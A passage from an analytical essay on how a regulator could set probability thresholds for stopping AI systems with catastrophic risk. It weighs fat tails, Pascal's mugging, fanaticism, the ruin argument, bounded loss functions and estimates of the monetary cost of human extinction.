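| 1/11 of today's | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/101 of today's | 13 | 63 |
| 1/1,001 of today's | 13 | 298 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

In the first row, the two forecasts are almost equally alarming. If the value stops rising a little earlier, the thin-tailed forecast is the more alarming one. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail alone doesn't settle how much to spend. He also points out that society could not spend 10% of its income on avoiding each of twelve catastrophes. The lower rows are less reassuring, because the choice of limit hardly matters with the thin tail but determines the answer with the fat tail.

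Nordhaus objects to the same utility function with the example of an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If a strike would reduce consumption to zero, the function implies that people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He takes this as evidence that the function is unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive.

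He also shows that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. Suppose the probability density of very low consumption, C, is proportional to Cᵃ, and the value of an extra unit of consumption is 1/C^η, where η measures aversion to risk. The expected value of that extra unit is infinite only if η is at least a + 1. He estimated values of a between about 2.3 and 4.5, using economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and a smaller set of consumption disasters. At his typical figure of 3, η must be at least 4, which he considers more risk aversion than people normally show.

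This evidence is weaker than it looks. At his lowest estimates, an η of about 3.3 would be enough, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. National collapses are also a poor guide to human extinction, because each one left survivors and an extinction would have left nobody to record it.

A better objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they make no difference to what people should do, however bad they are. Similarly, the theorem could support stopping an AI system only if stopping it made the worst outcomes less likely. If both choices leave a fat tail, both have infinite expected losses and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

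Weitzman replied in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) that his critics had wrongly concentrated on infinity, which he calls a "side show". Changing the utility function or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on how this is done. He gives an example based on the $10 million that Americans implicitly place on a life, or about 200 years of average income. At that rate, avoiding a 5% chance of the death of humanity would be worth ten years of everybody's income. He calls this example "extraordinarily nonrobust", and the true figure could be much lower because the event would be centuries away, or much higher because it would end humanity and not just one life.

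In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman wants economists to keep calculating, and looks for a middle ground between "Hamlet-like paralysis" and treating catastrophe as an ordinary input. He suggests trying many assumptions about the extremes and trusting only conclusions that hold under all of them. He also thinks a policymaker who is equally unsure whether the tail is fat or thin should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because wrongly assuming a thin tail is the worse mistake.

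Weitzman asked whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if taken too literally, and admitted he did not have the full answer. He included runaway computer systems in a short list of other possible catastrophes but did not analyse them. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any AI risk calculation that leaves out the worst outcomes, but it doesn't supply a threshold, so it can't justify a ban by itself.

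### Pascal's mugging

The theorem needs a probability distribution and a utility function. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a thought experiment that gets a similar result from a single threat. In the version quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

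The arrows are a compact way to write enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion levels high. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is far larger still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but refusing has the lower expected loss only if the probability of a lie is extraordinarily high. One formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. If adding another arrow to the number of victims takes five more bits, the threat becomes 32 times less probable, but the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write down. Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a dialogue also called *Pascal's Mugging*, shows the weakness more plainly. The mugger first gets Pascal to state how unlikely the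 mugger is to keep his promise, then promises a reward large enough to outweigh that improbability.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of the threat being real should shrink in proportion to the number of victims, because very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many. That would cancel the growth in the stakes. But Yudkowsky later pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that no evidence could then make the threat believable. Even if the stranger tore a hole in the sky, the likelihood ratio of that observation would be too small to overcome a prior of one in 3^^^^3.

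Both sides can use the same trick on a regulator who applies the rule with no upper limit on losses. A campaigner could claim that the next AI system might torture 3^^^^3 simulated people, and its developer could claim that it might rescue even more. The decision would then depend on who named the larger number. This flaw in the calculation doesn't support a ban. Possible fixes include bounding the loss function and ignoring tiny probabilities.

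High stakes alone don't make an ordinary argument about AI danger a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that the problem also requires very small probabilities, though people sometimes apply the name to any case with high stakes. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, or even one in a thousand, is making a claim that others can dispute with evidence.

### Is it so bad to be fanatical?

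Most people take the mugging as proof that something is wrong with the calculation, but the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson disagrees. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), he defends the view that any chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than a guaranteed modest good. For losses, the matching view is that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough disaster is worse than a guaranteed but limited harm.

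One of his arguments works by small steps. Applied to losses, it starts with the certain death of one person. A 99% chance of a million deaths is surely worse, and a 98% chance of a trillion deaths is worse again. Each step reduces the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the deaths by a million. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is below one in a trillion and the number of deaths is 10^16,500. If every step makes things worse, the tiny chance at the end must be worse than the certain death at the start.

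Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that a series of changes for the worse can end in a better outcome, or that at some step no increase in deaths, however large, could outweigh a 1% fall in the probability. Both claims are awkward, but the second is easier to accept than it sounds. The later steps involve far more people than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and people have little reason to trust their judgement about such cases.

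Wilkinson also objects that someone who rejects fanaticism might turn down a gamble while knowing that research into ancient India would lead them to accept it, whatever the research found. This can happen because the total value of the world depends partly on how well people lived in the past, and uncertainty about that can affect how a non-fanatic ranks gambles today. Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, though restricted versions can still support it. Russell finds all the consistent positions very strange.

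Unlike the mugging, Wilkinson's argument defends acting on expected value even when tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine it. But it doesn't favour prohibition in particular, because tiny chances of enormous benefits count too. A developer could appeal to the possibility that AI will help create a vast and happy civilisation. If neither the benefits nor the losses have a limit, the expected benefit and expected loss may both be infinite, and then there is no overall expected value to act on.

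### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues defended a strict precautionary principle in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), with genetically modified crops as their main example. They apply it only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible on a global scale. They would not apply it to nuclear power, for instance, because they expect the harm from an accident to stay local. Critics object that a precautionary person could never cross the road, but Taleb and his colleagues reply that the principle doesn't apply there because a traffic accident doesn't wipe out humanity.

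They argue that small risks of ruin add up. If each of N independent exposures has a probability q of causing ruin, the probability of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With q at one in a thousand, this probability reaches 63% after a thousand exposures and 99.3% after five thousand. An average over many bets is misleading if losing one of them rules out any later bets, as extinction would. Extinction raised the same difficulty in the worked example.

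The arithmetic is correct, but ruin is certain only if the risk q does not fall quickly enough. If q started at one in a thousand and halved with each new AI system, the total risk could never exceed one in 500. If q stayed at one in a billion, the total risk from a thousand systems would be only about one in a million. A regulator can apply the ordinary rule in both cases by counting the risk of the whole series instead of one system at a time.

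Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite, because it continues forever, and that no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Like other arguments from infinite losses, this one supports a ban only if the ban itself has no chance of ending in ruin, and it gives no way to distinguish a slightly risky technology from a very risky one.

Their principle also needs a way to decide which activities could cause ruin. Weitzman had considered modified crops five years earlier and thought disaster extremely unlikely, because evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations and engineered plants would probably compete badly in the wild. Taleb and colleagues see a basic difference between the small changes from nature and traditional farming, which stay local while they are tested, and engineered changes, which spread worldwide at once. This disagreement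 is about biology, so the mathematics of ruin can't resolve it.

For AI, the ruin argument supports prohibition more strongly than the dismal theorem or Pascal's mugging does, because developers keep releasing more capable systems and copies can spread quickly. But the argument depends on evidence that each release carries a real chance of ruin and that this chance isn't falling fast. A regulator with such evidence who put the risk at one in a thousand per system would have to stop each system even without the ruin argument, as long as a missed catastrophe is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm (R above 999).

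## Does a bounded loss function prevent a blanket prohibition?

A bounded loss function scores outcomes so that no loss, however terrible, can exceed a fixed maximum. If that maximum keeps R from rising above some number K, then p* cannot fall below

1/(1 + K),

no matter how much worse the catastrophe gets. This keeps the threshold above zero, but it may still be lower than any probability of danger that the evidence can establish. If p_min is the lowest attainable probability, a bound guarantees that the regulator can still clear some systems only if

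1/(1 + K) > p_min, which is the same as K < (1 − p_min)/p_min.

Three of the earlier examples, all with a base rate of 1%, give these limits:

| Evidence of safety | Lowest attainable probability | A bound rules out a ban if K is below |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on the pass/fail test | 1 in 892 | 891 |
| Many tests, when 1% of dangerous systems would pass them all | at best 1 in 9,900 | 9,900 |
| A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed | about 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |

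K = 100 is below all three limits, and K = 10⁹ is above all of them. Both loss functions are bounded, but if the catastrophe is bad enough, a regulator who uses K = 10⁹ has to stop everything.

With the bell-curve test, the rule never becomes a complete ban, but the two bounds lead to very different policies. At K = 100, the cutoff score cannot fall below 0.995, so the regulator never stops more than about 16% of safe systems. The total loss from 10,000 systems is then at most about 3,160, compared with 9,900 for a ban. At K = 10⁹, the regulator could clear as few as about one safe system in a trillion.

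K also depends on how much harm the false alarm does. Suppose the greatest possible loss is 100 and a needless one-year delay counts as a loss of 1, so K is 100. If the harm of a delay is proportional to its length, K is 36,500 for a needless one-day delay. Under the same loss function, much weaker evidence can therefore justify a short delay than a long one. This seems sensible, but it means that a maximum loss does not set a single lowest threshold for every decision.

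### Do the axioms of rational choice require a bound?

Decision theorists had reasons to want bounded scores long before anyone applied such scores to AI. They usually work with utility, which is higher for better outcomes, so an upper limit on losses is a lower limit on utility.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is continuity. Suppose that releasing a safe system is better than stopping it needlessly, and that a needless stop is better than extinction. Continuity then requires that a gamble with some small enough, nonzero chance of extinction, and a safe release otherwise, is better than a needless stop. If stopping is equally bad whether or not the system is dangerous, the gamble and the stop are equally good when the chance of extinction is p*.

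For any given catastrophe, continuity requires p* to be above zero and R to be finite. But p* could keep shrinking as catastrophes get worse, so continuity does not require a single limit for all of them. Kaivanto can therefore use the axiom to exclude infinite losses and still let his regulator come arbitrarily close to stopping everything.

A bound does follow if continuity also has to hold for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. When losses have no limit, the endless list of disasters from the previous section has an infinite expected loss, although each disaster on it has a finite loss. This is called a St Petersburg gamble, after an old puzzle about a game with an infinite expected prize. Any chance of facing the list, however small, would be worse than a needless stop, which violates continuity. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*,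 trace this point back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

A second argument uses two independent copies of the list. Facing the first copy is worse than any single outcome of the second, since each outcome is finite. It seems to follow that the first copy is worse than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is worse than the first, which is a contradiction. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives people's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. One of its axioms works in much the same way as this argument, and the axioms together imply that utility is bounded.

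People with unbounded utility can also lose money for nothing. In an example from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), someone holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game with slightly improved prizes. Whatever prize comes up, they would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game, because the prize is finite and the game's expected value is infinite. They foresee this and pay $50 in advance to make the swap impossible, though they could have kept the prize for free by not swapping. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends bounded utility with a related argument by the philosopher Vann McGee about an endless series of bets, but concedes that nobody has time to place infinitely many bets.

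None of these arguments shows how large the bound should be. Utility has no natural unit, so a bound only means that the worst loss is K times as bad as a false alarm, for some finite K. Both K = 100 and K = 10⁹ satisfy the axioms. As Kosonen points out, a bounded theory with a very high limit can still have implications that look fanatical.

The arguments also depend on gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and theorists have found ways to allow these without bounding utility. The axioms from Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, allow them as long as each gamble has a finite expected utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* similarly extends Savage's results and von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* removes the bound by dropping the requirement that people can rank every pair of options.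 A regulator who works from a finite list of scenarios faces no infinite gambles anyway. The axioms make a bounded loss function defensible, but they don't require such a regulator to use one or help with choosing K.

The mathematical economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects that bounded expected utility gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. In *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009), she proves that one of Arrow's axioms amounts to ignoring rare events, meaning that changing the outcome of an improbable enough event never changes which of two options is better.

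A larger K allows less probable events to change which of two options ranks higher. Suppose the options' expected losses differ by the loss from one false alarm. Changing their outcomes in an event with probability q shifts that difference by at most 2Kq, so it cannot reverse the ranking if q is below 1/(2K). That threshold is 1 in 200 at K = 100 and 1 in 2 billion at K = 10⁹. Chichilnisky's objection is therefore serious for the regulator with K = 100 but barely matters for the one with K = 10⁹.

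She proposes adding a term to expected utility that responds to extreme outcomes, however rare. Her example is maximising expected utility while minimising the worst losses in a catastrophe. For AI, this could bring back the problem with infinite losses. If the extra term depended only on the worst possible loss, better safety evidence would not reduce that term.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

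Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawback of a bound with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

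Like Wilkinson's argument by small steps, the story leaves only three options. Under a reckless theory, every swap is an improvement, which makes the theory fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. Under a timid theory, some swap is not an improvement, and would not be one however large the new payoff was. The third option is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each swap can then be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first.

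The same choice arises for losses. Anyone who minimises expected loss is timid about losses if their loss function is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded, so a regulator who adopts a bounded loss function has chosen timidity.

To see what that involves, suppose again that a false alarm does as much harm as a thousand deaths. Let D be the size of a catastrophe measured in false alarms, so that D is 8 million if everyone alive dies. One simple bounded function with K = 100 is

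loss = 100D/(D + 99).

This gives a loss of 1 when D is 1 and approaches 100 as D grows.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | p* without a bound | p* with this bounded function |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 800,000 | 1 in 801 | 1 in 90 |
| 8 million | 1 in 8,001 | 1 in 100 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 101 |

The last catastrophe in the table is a thousand times larger than the one before it, but the threshold falls only from 1.00% to 0.99%. A regulator using this loss function who had to allow one of two systems would choose one with a 1% chance of killing everybody over one with a 1.02% chance of killing eight million people.

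Bounding losses also makes people take extreme risks to avoid moderate harms, which Beckstead and Thomas consider especially implausible. With this function, a 50% chance of extinction and the certain death of 99,000 people both have an expected loss of 50. The regulator would therefore accept a 50% chance of extinction to avoid the certain death of 100,000 people.

A higher bound makes the coin toss less absurd but the tests less useful. With the same kind of function and K = 100,000, the regulator prefers the coin toss to certain deaths only if more than about 98 million people would die. That is still hard to defend, and K is already at the limit for a safety argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. At K = 10⁹, the threshold rises to about four billion deaths, half of everyone alive, but p* for extinction is then about 1 in 7.9 million, and none of the evidence in the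 first table can show that the risk is that low. The conflict would be milder if a false alarm did much more harm than a thousand deaths, since the same K would then represent more lives.

Defenders of a bound sometimes reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about enormous numbers. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point in defending recklessness. This reply is fair for 10^50,000 years of life, but much less convincing for the difference between eight million deaths and eight billion. A bound low enough to keep ordinary tests useful must remove most of that difference from the loss.

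A regulator who is unsure whether losses are bounded can still end up with a very low threshold. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident in the loss function with K = 100, but thinks there is a 1% chance that losses have no bound and that R is 8 million. If the regulator averages the two theories, counting a false alarm as equally bad in both, R comes to about 80,000 and p* falls to about 1 in 80,000. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that, on the standard way of averaging moral theories, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes the average reckless. They note that acting on whichever theory seems most likely to be right avoids this.

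*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by their paper, argues for a more relaxed response, in which people treat decision theory as a tool and set it aside when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history. That may well be right about deals with the devil, but it is less useful to a regulator, who still has to decide how much evidence is enough and explain the decision to the companies affected.

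### Why distant events start to matter

So far, the bounded function has covered only the losses at stake in the decision. If it covers all the losses in the world, losses from long ago can change what the regulator should do now.

Suppose historians discover that an ancient plague killed eight million more people than anyone had thought. Adding these deaths to the total puts the world on a flatter part of the curve, where any further loss counts for less. A catastrophe that kills everyone now adds about 1.2 to the loss instead of 100, but the loss from a false alarm shrinks much more, from 1 to 0.00015. Their ratio, R, therefore rises from 100 to about 8,100. Before the discovery, the regulator would have allowed a system that had passed the pass/fail test, because its 1 in 892 probability of danger was well below the threshold of 1 in 101. Afterwards the threshold is about 1 in 8,100, and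 the regulator should stop the same system. Total losses are still bounded, but the bound no longer keeps R below 100.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has some problem of this kind, unless it gives less weight to what happens far away. Suppose someone can choose between a tiny chance of creating a few happy lives and a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second is obviously better. But a timid theory will sometimes fail to rank it higher because of lives that might exist in another galaxy and that the choice cannot affect.

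A bound on value can even lead people to chase tiny probabilities, the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) imagines somebody who is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people but thinks there is a one in 10¹⁸ chance that they are alone in it. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big, and the other adds a single life if it is small. If ten billion lives are already close enough to the upper limit of value, a bounded theory favours the second option. Barrett calls this worse than fanatical. He thinks people should reject fanaticism by discounting tiny probabilities rather than by bounding value.

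The main reply on behalf of bounded views is that rival views have the same trouble with distant events. In a draft of *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) adapts an earlier proof to show this. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and n is the number of tosses. Game W creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Games X and Y also depend on one toss of a second coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life; if tails, X creates one life fewer than twice W's total. Y swaps these two outcomes.

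X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so W is better than X, and for the same reason W is better than Y. If distant events never mattered, playing W both here and in another galaxy would have to be better than playing X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so the two combinations are equally good. So if only the number of lives matters and that number has no upper limit, either distant events sometimes matter or better odds of every result do not make a game better.

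This weakens the objection without removing it, because the contradiction arises only in games with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the plague example has only a few. Russell shows that one can consistently hold that distant events never matter in choices with finitely many outcomes, though he sees no obvious reason to accept this narrower principle and reject the broad one. In the plague example, an unbounded theory can give the same answer before and after the historians' discovery, which is impossible with a bound on the world's total losses.

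Russell also describes a bounded theory that avoids the problem by scoring nearby and distant events with separate bounded functions and adding the results. If ancient plagues count as distant, the discovery leaves R at 100. The drawback is that where people live matters morally. Once the distant score is close to its maximum, no further improvement far away can make up for a large loss nearby. A regulator responsible for people alive today might accept that, but it is an odd feature for a theory of what is good overall.

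### Which side the bound falls on

A bound can apply to losses, to gains or to both, and each has a different effect on the threshold. Suppose a safe AI system would save a billion lives, a dangerous one would kill eight billion people, and stopping either has no other effect. With G as the gain and L as the loss, the regulator should stop the system when the probability of danger exceeds

p* = G/(G + L).

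Here R is L/G, because a false alarm means forgoing the gain G. Limiting losses reduces L and so raises the threshold. Limiting gains has the opposite effect because it reduces G.

| What cannot count for more than a million lives | p* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 9 |
| Losses | 99.9% |
| Gains | 1 in 8,001 |
| Losses and gains | 50% |

The regulator's policy ranges from allowing systems that are almost certainly deadly to stopping ones that are almost certainly safe, even though the facts are the same in every row. When both limits apply, saving a billion people counts as much as killing eight billion.

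Economists often use utility functions that limit gains, which favours a ban. In the version that Weitzman's theorem used, −1/C, utility is −1 at today's consumption and can never rise above 0, however rich people become. Infinite wealth would be a gain of 1, the same size as the loss from halving consumption, and larger cuts can cause losses without limit. If a safe system made everyone infinitely rich and a dangerous one cut consumption by 99%, the regulator should stop any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. For a cut of 99.9%, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000. The same limit on gains affects how much risk people should accept in some of the economist Charles Jones's models of AI.

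The axiomatic arguments support limits on both gains and losses, since an infinite gamble can be built from either prizes or disasters. Outside those arguments, a limit on losses is harder to defend than a limit on gains. An extra year of happiness might matter less to someone who has already had a billion happy years, but Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that extra years of suffering become less bad in the same way.

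One reply is that badness has no limit, but the weight it gets in decisions does. Barrett finds this more promising but leaves open whether it solves the problem or just moves it. The regulator would then have to tell the public that eight billion deaths are a thousand times as bad as eight million, but that they count almost the same in setting the official threshold.

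## What figure could cap the cost of human extinction?

To set an upper bound on the loss, a regulator has to decide how bad the worst outcome is. One option is to use an estimate of the monetary cost of extinction, since governments already weigh lives against money when they write safety rules for cars and aircraft. These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and so do the resulting thresholds.

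### Everyone now alive

The usual starting point is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Government agencies estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million, a standard figure in American safety policy.

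For the 8.2 billion people now alive, this comes to $82,000 trillion, or about 820 years of the world's consumption. Suppose delaying a safe AI system would cost $1.2 trillion. Then R is about 68,000, and the regulator should delay any system with more than a 1 in 68,000 chance of being dangerous. If permanently banning a safe system would forgo benefits worth $1,000 trillion today, R is 82 and the threshold for a ban is about 1.2%.

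Some of the earlier evidence can meet these thresholds. A safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower the probability of danger to about 1 in 100,000, just low enough to avoid the delay. Tests that 1% of dangerous systems would always pass can't lower it below 1 in 9,900, so a regulator with only those tests would delay every system but could still decide against a ban.

### Posner's sums

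In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction much lower, at $600 trillion, according to Parson's (2007) review, *The Big One*. Posner took six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. He accepted that people in rich countries value a life at a few million dollars, but proposed dividing that value by a hundred for risks below one in a million.

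Posner argued for placing a lower value on a life when the risk is very small, because studies of what people pay for safety don't cover such small risks and people tend to ignore them. Parson answers that missing data are no evidence for a lower value, and that people often overestimate small risks they dread or can't control. Lowering the value also counts the small probability twice, because an expected-cost calculation already multiplies the loss by that probability.

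It also leads to strange prices, with some smaller disasters priced above extinction. An asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people would have an annual probability above one in a million, so Posner valued those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3,000 trillion. That is five times his price for extinction. In a talk that Reason reported, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1,000 trillion, which is also more than his price for extinction.

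Posner applied the $600 trillion figure to the Brookhaven collider. He put its total cost at $1.7 billion and its benefits at $250 million a year, for a net gain of about $400 million over ten years. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance per year that it would destroy the Earth, which was between the upper limits from two groups of physicists. That made the expected loss about $500 million, which exceeded the net gain by about $100 million.

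This answer depends on the assumed risk and the value placed on a life. With Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 in a billion per year, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and the collider's benefits easily exceed it. If each life is then worth $2 million instead of $50,000, the loss rises to about $400 million and almost exactly cancels the gain. The benefits are also uncertain, since Posner suspected that their true value might be close to zero.

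### What people would pay for safety

Jones assumes AI development will go ahead and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

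The best amount to spend also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best amount is then 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different figures, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce.

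If everything else in the main example stays the same, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about 0.24%. That is 160 times the threshold for a delay, even though both calculations value a life at $10 million. The delay threshold is lower because the rule assumes that a delay costing about 1% of a year's world output removes the whole risk, while spending the same share in Jones's model removes less than 0.5% of it.

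In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They call that reduction a low bar but do not derive it. It would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $646 billion if each life is valued at $7 million and discounted by 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

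On these figures, the package is worth its cost if it removes even a 1 in 1,600 chance of such a catastrophe. Including deaths abroad would lower the threshold further. A cap on the cost of extinction depends just as much on whose lives count. A regulator who counted only 330 million Americans, at $10 million each, would have a threshold of about 1 in 2,750 for the $1.2 trillion delay, instead of 1 in 68,000 when everyone in the world is counted.

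### Adding future generations

Whether to count people who would never be born is a moral question. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it harms those alive, but it can't harm people who never exist. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of every good life that would have followed.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives that might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is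 worth a delay of over ten million years.

We can estimate R, the ratio of the loss from extinction to the loss from delay, without dollar figures. If the future would last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of that value, so R is about a billion. For a delay of ten million years, R is about 100.

Bostrom later gave a more modest estimate, in which one billion people live on Earth for another billion years. With lifespans of a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that humanity is very unlikely to last that long. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so, it would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. If r is the risk per century, the expected number of centuries still to come is

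(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, which is close to what several prominent writers on the subject believe, humanity's expected future is four centuries. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives then fall to four billion. Birth rates could also keep the number low. Thorstad cites projections by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue, even with no risk of extinction.

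People who think the risk of extinction is high should expect humanity to have a shorter future, and so less to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that if the risk per century stays constant, removing all of this century's risk gains only one extra century on average, because every later century is still dangerous. The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls permanently to a very low level. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for this.

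But the reply can have a large effect even if it is unlikely to be right. A 1% chance of Bostrom's long future is worth 10¹⁴ expected lives, which would put the threshold for the $1.2 trillion delay at about 1 in 830 million. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people, and a one in a trillion trillion chance of that is still worth 10²⁸ lives. A regulator who averages over the estimates therefore gets a cap that depends almost entirely on the largest one.

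### Adding a discount rate

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight the later they come. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies have used discount rates of 2%, 3% and 7% a year. In Bostrom's modest scenario, ten million people are born every year. At $10 million per life, each year's births are worth $100 trillion. At a 2% discount rate, a billion years of these births are worth only $5,000 trillion today, about a sixteenth of the value of the people now alive.

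The table gives the thresholds for the same two decisions with different caps. Each life is worth $10 million, except in the first row.

| What the cap includes | Loss, in trillions of dollars | Threshold for a delay costing $1.2 trillion | Threshold for a ban forgoing $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's estimate | 600 | 1 in 501 | 62.5% |
| Everyone now alive | 82,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1.2% |
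| The living and one future generation, each of whose members counts double | 246,000 | 1 in 205,000 | 0.4% |
| The living and 30 billion future births | 382,000 | 1 in 318,000 | 0.26% |
| The living and 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 billion | 1 in 83 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| The same, with a 20% risk of extinction per century | 122,000 | 1 in 102,000 | 0.8% |
| The same 10¹⁶ lives, discounted at 2% a year instead | 87,000 | 1 in 72,500 | 1.1% |

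The third row follows Jones, who doubles the value because a newborn has more life ahead than a typical adult. In his main example, adding this generation raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

Discounting future lives brings the thresholds almost back to where they were before the regulator counted any future people, but it is hard to defend. The minister and economist Andrew Leigh points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives in 500 years. A small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out anyway is easier to justify. The 20% risk per century works much like a discount rate of 0.22% a year, and it moves the thresholds nearly as far as discounting does.

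Shulman and Thornley argue on political grounds that governments should count the interests of the living, plus whatever the living are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. A government that gave future lives their full weight, they say, would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. If Americans would each give $5 a year, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild. This approach respects voters, but it makes the weight of future people depend on how much the present generation cares about them.

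### Does a sum of small risks measure the end of humanity?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals. Multiplying it by the number of people alive assumes that losing all of humanity is exactly as bad as losing the same number of people one at a time. Extinction could be worse, because nobody would be left to carry on any family, culture or project.

Government spending suggests a lower figure. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) makes a rough calculation that an American asteroid-deflection programme costing about $3 billion cut by 1.2 in 100,000 the ten-year risk of an impact that would wipe out the US population. That implies a value of only about $750,000 per American life. Applying this value to everyone alive would put the threshold for the $1,000 trillion ban at 14%.

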